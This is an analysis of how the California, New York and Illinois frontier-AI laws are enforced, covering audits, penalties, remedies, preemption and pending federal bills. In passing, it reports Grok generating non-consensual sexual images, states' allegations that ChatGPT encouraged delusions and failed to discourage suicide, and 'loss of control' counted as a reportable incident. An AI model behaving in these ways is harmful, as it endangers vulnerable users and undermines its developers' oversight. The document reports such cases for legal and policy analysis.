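From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the act, which covers frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The audits will give the state's attorney general a regular source of leads. Latham & Watkins note that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly.

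A company that becomes a large developer has 90 days before the audit duty begins. For example, if its revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029 and the audit duty begins on 1 April 2029.

#### What the auditor checks

The audit tests compliance, so the auditor need not repeat any capability test. Suppose a company promises in its framework to run a trial with 400 novices before each release. The auditor would check that the trial took place, that 400 people took part, that the published result matches the records and that the right committee saw it in time. The auditor would not have to decide whether 400 people were enough, and a company that had promised a trial with ten could also pass. But the auditor can't ignore the results, because section 10 includes the ban on misleading statements, and checking a published score may require going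 back to the raw data.

The duty to report incidents to the state is in section 15, which the audit does not cover. An auditor could therefore find a company fully compliant even if it had hidden a reportable injury, unless the company had also promised in its framework to report such events.

#### Who may do it

The Illinois General Assembly barred any auditor if either the auditor or the developer has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but can't make payment depend on the result. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. Accountants have long had auditing standards for financial statements, but no settled equivalent exists for judging an AI safety framework.

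The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that earns $20 million a year from a developer for other consulting may also audit that developer. An attorney general could argue that a firm with that much revenue at stake has a financial interest. The firm could answer that auditors normally use the term for owning shares or debt, and that the act handles other conflicts by making the auditor disclose them. The firm's reading is closer to professional usage, but it would leave the public with weak protection, since the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year.

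The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including the unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The finished report must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry them out
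- the people who took part, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages conflicts
- the method and the kinds of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The audit standard, "substantially complied", is looser than the penalty section, which covers any failure by a developer to comply with its own framework. A developer could therefore pass its audit and still be sued over a single failure. A bad audit isn't itself a violation, but the deviations it lists would give the attorney general much of the evidence for a suit.

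#### What the attorney general receives

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. If the auditor delivers the report on 1 June 2028, the deadline is 1 July. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports could arrive much later.

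The state has no automatic right to the unredacted report. The act lets the agency and the attorney general request access to it, but only "with redactions", which adds almost nothing to the copy they already have. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given the attorney general the unredacted report on request, according to the California Legislature.

The Illinois act also exempts from public records requests any unredacted audit report "in the possession of the Agency or the Attorney General". Legislators must therefore have expected that either office might obtain one, most likely through a subpoena or a lawsuit. Section 30 preserves existing rights and remedies, which supports the view that the attorney general can still use these tools, although a developer could object that the act specifies exactly what the attorney general may see.

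The developer must keep the unredacted report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". If "a frontier model" means any frontier model, a company that always has one deployed must keep the report indefinitely.

### Penalties

The largest possible penalty depends on the state and on whether the developer has violated the act before. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* and the Illinois act use the same figures. In all three states, the amount must reflect how severe the violation was, so these are ceilings:

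| | First violation | Each later violation | Three violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| New York | $1 million | $3 million | $7 million |
| Illinois | $1 million | $3 million | $7 million |
| All three states | | | $17 million |

That total, $17 million, is about 3.4% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to these penalties, which would have revenue just over $500 million. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it is less than 0.1%, or about seven and a half hours of sales.

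The maximum penalties used to be ten times higher. California's legislature cut the state's maximum from $10 million while passing SB 53. New York reduced its maximums from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Current penalties alone will rarely change a decision to release a model. Suppose finishing a promised test would delay a release by two weeks and cost $30 million in sales. A developer that skipped the test and was certain to pay the maximum penalty for a first violation in every state would lose $3 million. Bad publicity and the prospect of a long investigation are probably better deterrents.

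#### Counting violations

The acts do not explain how to count violations, and the count can affect the total penalty more than the maximum per violation does. If a company publishes its framework 40 days late in California, that could count as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or as 40 violations, with a maximum of $40 million.

An attorney general could argue that each of those days without publication was a separate violation. But there is strong reason to doubt this, because California set a daily penalty explicitly for a different AI law in the neighbouring chapter of its code. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4* makes each day "a discrete violation", with a penalty of $5,000. Illinois charges $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement but sets no daily rate for the violations in the table. Since both legislatures wrote daily penalties for other violations,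 a court would probably count only one here.

Other failures are harder to count. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers involved three models and four risks, so an attorney general might allege three violations, one for each release, or 12, one for each missing tier. The maximum penalty under California's act would be $3 million or $12 million.

The meaning of "subsequent violation" is also uncertain in New York and Illinois. The $7 million figure assumes that three violations in a single lawsuit count as one first violation and two later ones. A developer could argue that the higher rate applies only to companies that commit another violation after a court has ruled against them, which would cut the maximum to $3 million. Neither act mentions an earlier ruling, so the attorney general has the stronger textual argument.

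### Remedies the acts leave out

None of the acts expressly allows an attorney general to stop a release after a bad test result. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 does not require developers to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk they have found in a model already in use. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Bonta is now backing a bill to slow the development of AI. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a proposal to station independent auditors inside companies that build the most advanced models.

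The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that lied about its model's dangers would break all three laws but owe no civil penalty.

The New York and Illinois acts rule out private suits. California's act only reserves the civil penalty for the attorney general, which leaves limited room for private suits under the state's Unfair Competition Law. That law lets people who have lost money or property sue over a business practice that violates another law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed such a claim even though the other law gave private plaintiffs no right to sue. A customer who paid for a model because of a false safety report might bring a similar claim, mainly to get the money back or obtain a court order.

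A safety employee in California who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can sue the developer, and a court can award attorney's fees. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

### Suits under older laws

As of early December 2026, no investigation or suit under SB 53 appears to have become public. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has acted on AI under other laws. On 17 February, while investigating xAI over sexual images that its Grok model had generated without people's consent, he announced an AI oversight programme. *California Just Built an AI Enforcement Unit* (Ho, 2026) describes the programme as having investigators and subpoena power. Bonta's November suit over the Hugging Face attack also relies on general law.

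The older laws have two big advantages for an attorney general. They let a court order a company to change its conduct, and they can lead to much larger penalties. California's Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation, but in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973) the state's supreme court counted one violation for each person who received a false sales pitch. If a false safety claim reached 100,000 customers in California, the theoretical maximum would be:

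100,000 × $2,500 = $250 million

Courts often award far less than the maximum, but totals can reach this scale. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh.

Eight other state attorneys general took a similar approach when they sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". On the states' theory, they need to prove what OpenAI told the public and how the product behaved, but not that anyone faced a catastrophic risk.

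Consumer law is a poorer fit for the failures that the frontier acts address. A developer that sends the state no internal-use summary has not deceived any customers, and one that skips a biology trial it promised may not have caused anyone a loss. California's attorney general might still sue over such failures as "unlawful" business practices, since SB 53 leaves remedies under existing law in place. Such suits might also reach the smaller developers that SB 53's penalties do not cover.

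### Can vague promises be enforced?

Critics object that developers write the promises that an attorney general then enforces. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that nothing in SB 53 stops a large company from stating, in effect, "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". Any lawyer advising a developer has a reason to replace "ten working days" with "where appropriate", because the developer can lose a case only over the precise promise.

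The critics' example is a little overstated, because SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a company whose document contained no protocols would arguably have published no framework. A framework with too little detail is a more realistic problem, and New York is best placed to deal with it because the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) requires detail on each topic. The state's attorney general could therefore treat vagueness itself as a violation and sue.

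Defenders of these laws reply that binding commitments are worth having even when companies choose their own. AEI calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments. Before these laws, an attorney general seeking to punish a company for abandoning its safety policy would generally have had to argue that the policy had misled people. Under the new acts, breaking the policy is enough, and the critics accept that SB 53 makes companies legally answerable for their commitments.

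That is a good answer for promises companies have already made, but it does not stop them from promising less next year. xAI's move from quantitative thresholds to undefined risk tiers may be an early sign of this, though one company's revision is weak evidence. Because the penalties are so low, a large developer saves little money by being vague, although it may avoid an embarrassing lawsuit. An early suit against a framework too vague to violate would test the critics' objection. If a court ruled that such a framework does not comply with the act, developers would gain much less from promising little.

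## How far a state may go

None of the three enacted laws lets an attorney general block a release because a model did badly in its tests. Several other bills would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but no state has such a ban in force. The reasons are mostly political. The Constitution also limits what states may do, though less than people in Washington have argued.

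### Bills that went further

| Bill | Who chose the tests | Limit on release | What went to the attorney general | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | The developer | No release at unreasonable risk | Safety protocol, incident reports, yearly compliance statement | Vetoed |
| New York's original RAISE Act | The developer | No release at unreasonable risk | Safety protocol, incident reports | Signed in December 2025, replaced in March 2026 |
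| Illinois HB 4705 | The developer | No release or internal use at unreasonable risk | Incident reports, quarterly summaries of internal risk | Illinois enacted SB 315 instead |
| Illinois SB 3444 | The developer | None | A certificate, if the developer relied on a federal testing agreement | Illinois enacted SB 315 instead |

None of these bills specified which tests to run or required anyone outside the company to approve a release. An early draft of SB 1047 came closest. It would have made developers certify their models' safety to a new state division under penalty of perjury. The legislature dropped the division before passing the bill. The final version still required a yearly outside audit and records detailed enough for others to repeat the developer's tests.

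"Unreasonable risk" comes from negligence law, where courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. Suppose a $5 million safeguard would cut the chance that a model contributes to an attack killing 1,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000:

(0.001 − 0.0001) × 1,000 = 0.9 deaths prevented on average

US agencies typically value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which makes this safeguard worth about $12 million. Releasing the model without it would probably be unreasonable. If the safeguard cost $50 million, the developer would have a good defence, unless the true chances were ten times higher, which would make the safeguard worth about $117 million. A ban of this kind would apply to a company that promised little in its framework, but a judge would have to decide the case based on guesses about very rare events.

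SB 1047 also had much larger penalties. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. The developer of a model trained with $500 million of computing could therefore have faced a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

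In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection can't fully explain the veto, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. SB 53 differed from the vetoed bill mainly in dropping the release ban, the audit and the large penalties.

New York's original act applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Governor Hochul signed it only after the legislature agreed to amend it, and the amendments removed the release ban.

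HB 4705, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have given the attorney general the largest role. The office would have received the reports directly and could have updated the definitions of covered models and companies by rule. The bill also required a developer to write a safety plan that would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk "if successfully implemented", so an empty plan would not have complied. Its definition of an incident included the theft of model weights, and any loss of control that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would have been much more likely to qualify as an incident under this definition.

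SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, offered developers protection instead of penalties. A developer that published a safety protocol, followed it and published a transparency report would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. If its model helped someone kill 300 people with a nerve agent, the victims' families could not have won a lawsuit by showing only that the developer was careless. The bill would have given companies a strong reason to publish, but it would have removed the negligence claim, the kind of lawsuit that most encourages a company to be careful.

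Michigan's HB 4668 would require published safety protocols and a yearly outside audit. Massachusetts's S. 2630 appears to combine a safety plan with reports to the state. CSIS listed both as pending in June, and neither appears to have passed since. Both will lapse when their legislatures' two-year sessions end around the new year.

A state can also ask a court to impose restrictions that its legislature hasn't passed. Florida's attorney general wants a judge to bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The request goes further than any of the bills above because it would restrict development, not just release.

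### Federal preemption

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can override state law expressly, or it can regulate a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state law. Federal law also overrides a state law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Courts start with the federal statute's text and are usually reluctant to find that Congress displaced a state's ordinary power to protect public safety without saying so.

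The leading recent case is *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), in which the US Supreme Court let Kansas prosecute people who had used stolen identities to get jobs, although federal law also regulated their employment. The Court wrote that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the enforcement preferences of federal officers. An administration's wish for lighter regulation therefore does not by itself override a state law.

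No federal statute now sets general safety rules for frontier models, so a state can probably require a developer to assess its model for weapons help, publish a summary and file confidential reports. Nuclear weapons are the main exception. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that only the federal government may regulate the radiological safety of nuclear power plants. But in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), it let Virginia ban uranium mining because federal law did not regulate mining on private land.

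Federal secrecy law forbids uncleared staff from checking bomb designs against the correct answers, so a court would strike down a state law that required them to do so. The enacted laws avoid this problem because they leave the tests to the developer and let it redact what federal law requires it to keep secret.

### Free speech and compelled disclosure

The First Amendment restricts a government's power to make companies speak, and the test a court applies depends on the kind of speech the law compels. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, as long as the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. If the law compels opinions, or speech outside commerce, the state usually has to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a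 compelling interest, a test few laws pass.

The closest recent case is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies reveal their opinions on contested political questions. The decision doesn't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, though lawyers there would cite it.

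A developer challenging SB 53 would argue that "catastrophic risk" is also a contested opinion, and that a transparency report is not an advertisement. The state could answer that the report describes a product's measured abilities, much as a crash-test rating does. That answer is convincing for an experimental result, such as "30 of 200 novices succeeded", but weaker for a judgement, such as "this model poses an unacceptable risk". The enacted laws reduce this problem by letting the developer choose the thresholds and wording. A law that forced every company to print a state-written warning about extinction would be much easier to challenge in court.

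A required report can raise First Amendment problems even if it stays confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made online businesses assess in writing whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The attorney general could demand these assessments but had to keep them confidential. The court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, partly because it pressed companies to restrict lawful speech.

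This ruling is the most serious threat to a required weapons assessment. Developers could argue that a model's answers are speech, so a duty to judge which answers are dangerous resembles the duty the court rejected. But a laboratory trial measures whether people can carry out a dangerous task, and an agent's cyberattack would ordinarily count as conduct rather than speech. Preventing mass casualties is also about as compelling an interest as a state can have. The state laws would probably survive, although a court might object to particular duties to predict risk.

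For open-weight models, a release ban also raises the question of whether publishing the weights counts as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court that covers New York held that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court applied a more lenient test because the order targeted what the program did rather than any ideas it expressed. New York could have defended its original release ban in the same way.

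### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. If a state law treats both alike, a challenger usually has to show that the law's burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970).

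In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very tight pens. Nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that a law is almost automatically invalid because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere, and upheld the dismissal of the suit.

The case helps the states considerably. SB 53 changes what developers publish nationwide, but the pork law the Court upheld also changed farms across the country. SB 53 is also hard to call protectionist, because many of the developers it covers are based in California.

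The burden would grow if states required incompatible tests. Suppose a laboratory trial costs $3 million and 20 states each insist on their own version:

20 × $3 million = $60 million for each model

Twenty trials would also delay the release, and the last 19 would add little safety. Today one assessment and one system card can meet all three states' requirements, so a challenge of this kind would probably fail. A release ban is harder to defend, because a company that can't reliably keep a model out of one state might have to withhold it from every state. After *Ross*, that effect alone would not invalidate the ban, but a court would weigh it against the benefit to the state's residents.

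| Limit | Required weapons assessment | Published summary | Confidential report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Safe unless the test needs nuclear secrets or breaks another federal law | Safe if the developer can redact federal secrets | Safe with the same exception for secrets |
| Free speech | Probably safe as testing; written predictions of risk are open to challenge | Most exposed; measurements are safer than judgements | Facts about an incident are safe; opinions about risk are less so |
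| Interstate commerce | Safe while one assessment satisfies every state | Safe while the required contents match | Very safe, because the burden is small |

### Federal law in December 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the US attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order can direct federal lawyers and may affect grants, but it doesn't cancel any state law. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has argued that only Congress can do that. He is clearly right on the main point, though an agency can sometimes override state law too if Congress has given it the power to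 make binding rules.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Colorado's law concerned algorithmic discrimination, meaning AI output that might lead to unfair decisions about people, and the state had already repealed it, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). A policy statement describes an agency's view of the law and does not bind courts. This one would also be a poor fit for SB 53, which does not require a developer to alter a model's answers.

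The lawsuits so far have concerned other kinds of AI law:

- xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's act. The state replaced it on 14 May, before any court had ruled.
- In August, the department backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

Neither the task force nor a developer appears to have sued over the California, New York or Illinois frontier laws. Since the order does not name any state's frontier law as a target and the constitutional arguments are uncertain, the government may prefer easier cases.

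Political pressure has had more effect than litigation. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a frontier AI bill this year. It died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration could achieve this without legal power over Utah because it had some influence over the state's legislators.

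#### The bills in Congress

In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The next serious attempt, a narrower one, came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) wrote in a guide that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws, moving their main duties into federal law.

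The two sponsors then introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It was still pending in committee according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a law considerably stronger than the state ones:

| | State laws | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue last year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, measured over three years |
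| Outside check | Yearly compliance audit in Illinois only | Yearly compliance audit; for the very largest developers, a licensed body also judges whether risks are acceptable |
| Power to stop a model | None | The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Highest penalty for an ordinary breach | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation per day |

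The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers, which the state revenue test can miss. The daily penalty would also settle whether a late document counts as one violation or many. Under the summary's definition, critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to weights and loss of control even if no one is injured, so many of this year's incidents might have been reportable.

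A provisional emergency order to suspend a model would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 days, though the Secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. The developer could challenge an order, and the Secretary would have to justify it. None of the state bills in the earlier table gave an official the power to issue such an order.

In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent auditing or incident reporting. Because of the word "new", California could argue that the clause does not affect SB 53's existing obligations. A developer would point to the official summary, which names all three state laws as the clause's targets. Courts give the text more weight than a sponsor's summary, so Congress should say plainly whether the clause covers existing obligations.

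State attorneys general would keep some power, since each could opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal law. California's attorney general, who now has no right to see incident reports, might gain more information even though the state would lose its own act. Employees could be worse off. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the June draft included whistleblower protections, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* objects that the new bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

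On 19 November, Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Democrats take control of the House in January, so the House is more likely to start from that version. But it can be hard to decide which law is more protective. If a state requires reports within 24 hours but only after an injury, while the federal law allows 72 hours but covers near misses, each is stricter in one respect. Comparing the laws duty by duty would keep the stricter rule on each duty, but developers would then have to follow a mixture of state and federal rules.

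Senators are negotiating a separate bill. It would override state AI laws, require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of some unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. All bills pending in the current Congress lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

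#### The attorneys general's appeal

On 24 September, a bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to the leaders of Congress asking for federal regulation of AI. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026) puts their number at 26. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) gives a lower number in its headline, but the article lists New York and 23 other states, plus the District of Columbia and American Samoa, for a total of 26.

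The signatories included the attorneys general of all three states with frontier laws. They cited the Hugging Face attack and asked for federal oversight of safety testing, which they called "urgently needed to prevent future disasters", and for international cooperation on the pace of development. According to the Minnesota attorney general's office, they also wanted Congress to leave state AI regulation in place and give state attorneys general full authority to enforce the federal rules.

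Federal and state law overlap in many areas, including consumer protection and environmental policy, and attorneys general often enforce both, so their position is less contradictory than it may look. But developers would still have to follow two sets of rules, and the letter would be more persuasive to Congress if it explained how to avoid duplicate reports.

### Following a federal standard instead

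The state laws already partly address duplication. Under California's act, the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then comply with the state's incident-reporting section by telling the office that it intends to follow the federal standard and then following it. The federal standard does not have to require any report to California.

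Suppose a future federal rule gives developers 72 hours to report incidents to the Commerce Department, and California designates that rule as a substitute for its own. A developer that chooses to follow the federal rule and reports in 60 hours has complied with both. If it takes 100 hours, it has broken California law, even though California's own deadline is 15 days. The clause lets a developer replace its state duties with federal ones, but the attorney general can still sue a developer that fails to meet the federal ones.

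California's clause covers only incident reporting, so a developer that uses it must still publish its framework and transparency reports. New York and Illinois take a similar approach to equivalent federal standards, but Illinois would let a federal standard replace its yearly audit only if that standard required a comparable independent audit. The audit in the FRONTIER Act might qualify. The current voluntary federal reviews would not, because they test models and don't check whether a company kept its promises.

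SB 3444 would have made the exchange much easier. A developer with a suitable safety protocol could have gained the liability shield by agreeing to follow the European Union's code, or by signing an agreement that let a federal agency test its models. The attorney general would have received a certificate that the agreement existed, but not the test results. A developer could have kept the shield even if its model did badly in the federal tests. The act would also have lapsed once Congress passed overlapping requirements, however weak, which is a bad arrangement for a state that wants to protect its residents.

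### Who should set the rules

The case for national rules is strongest for weapons. A pathogen released in Ohio would spread to other states, and the federal government has the classified information and specialists needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. It can also negotiate with other countries, which a state can't. A single national system of licensed outside evaluators would make better use of the few people who can do this work than 50 state programmes competing for them. If California and New York disagreed about whether a model was safe, developers could face opposite orders based on the same tests.

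But Congress has had several years to write such rules and has not. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that in September House Speaker Mike Johnson called on the laboratories to regulate themselves, while Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted immediate action. Members were then about to leave Washington until after the election. Without the state laws, no U.S. statute would require a large developer to publish any assessment of whether its model helps with weapons.

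The need for classified knowledge also limits states less than it seems to. State officials need a clearance to judge an answer about warhead design, but they can notice without one that a company skipped a promised trial or published the wrong success rate. The enacted laws mostly require checks of this latter kind from state officials. A state would have a much weaker claim to competence if it wanted to set its own pass mark for nuclear help or overrule federal specialists on whether to release a model.

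The sensible division is for the federal government to run classified tests and decide when to stop a model, and for state attorneys general to help enforce honest reporting. The FRONTIER Act is fairly close to that, except that it limits stronger state rules. Whether that limit is worth accepting depends on how well the federal testing center, now called CAISSI, works. The June draft would have raised the center's funding from $15 million to $100 million a year. If Congress overrode the state laws but left the funding at $15 million, the center would have hardly any staff to enforce the national rules that replaced them.
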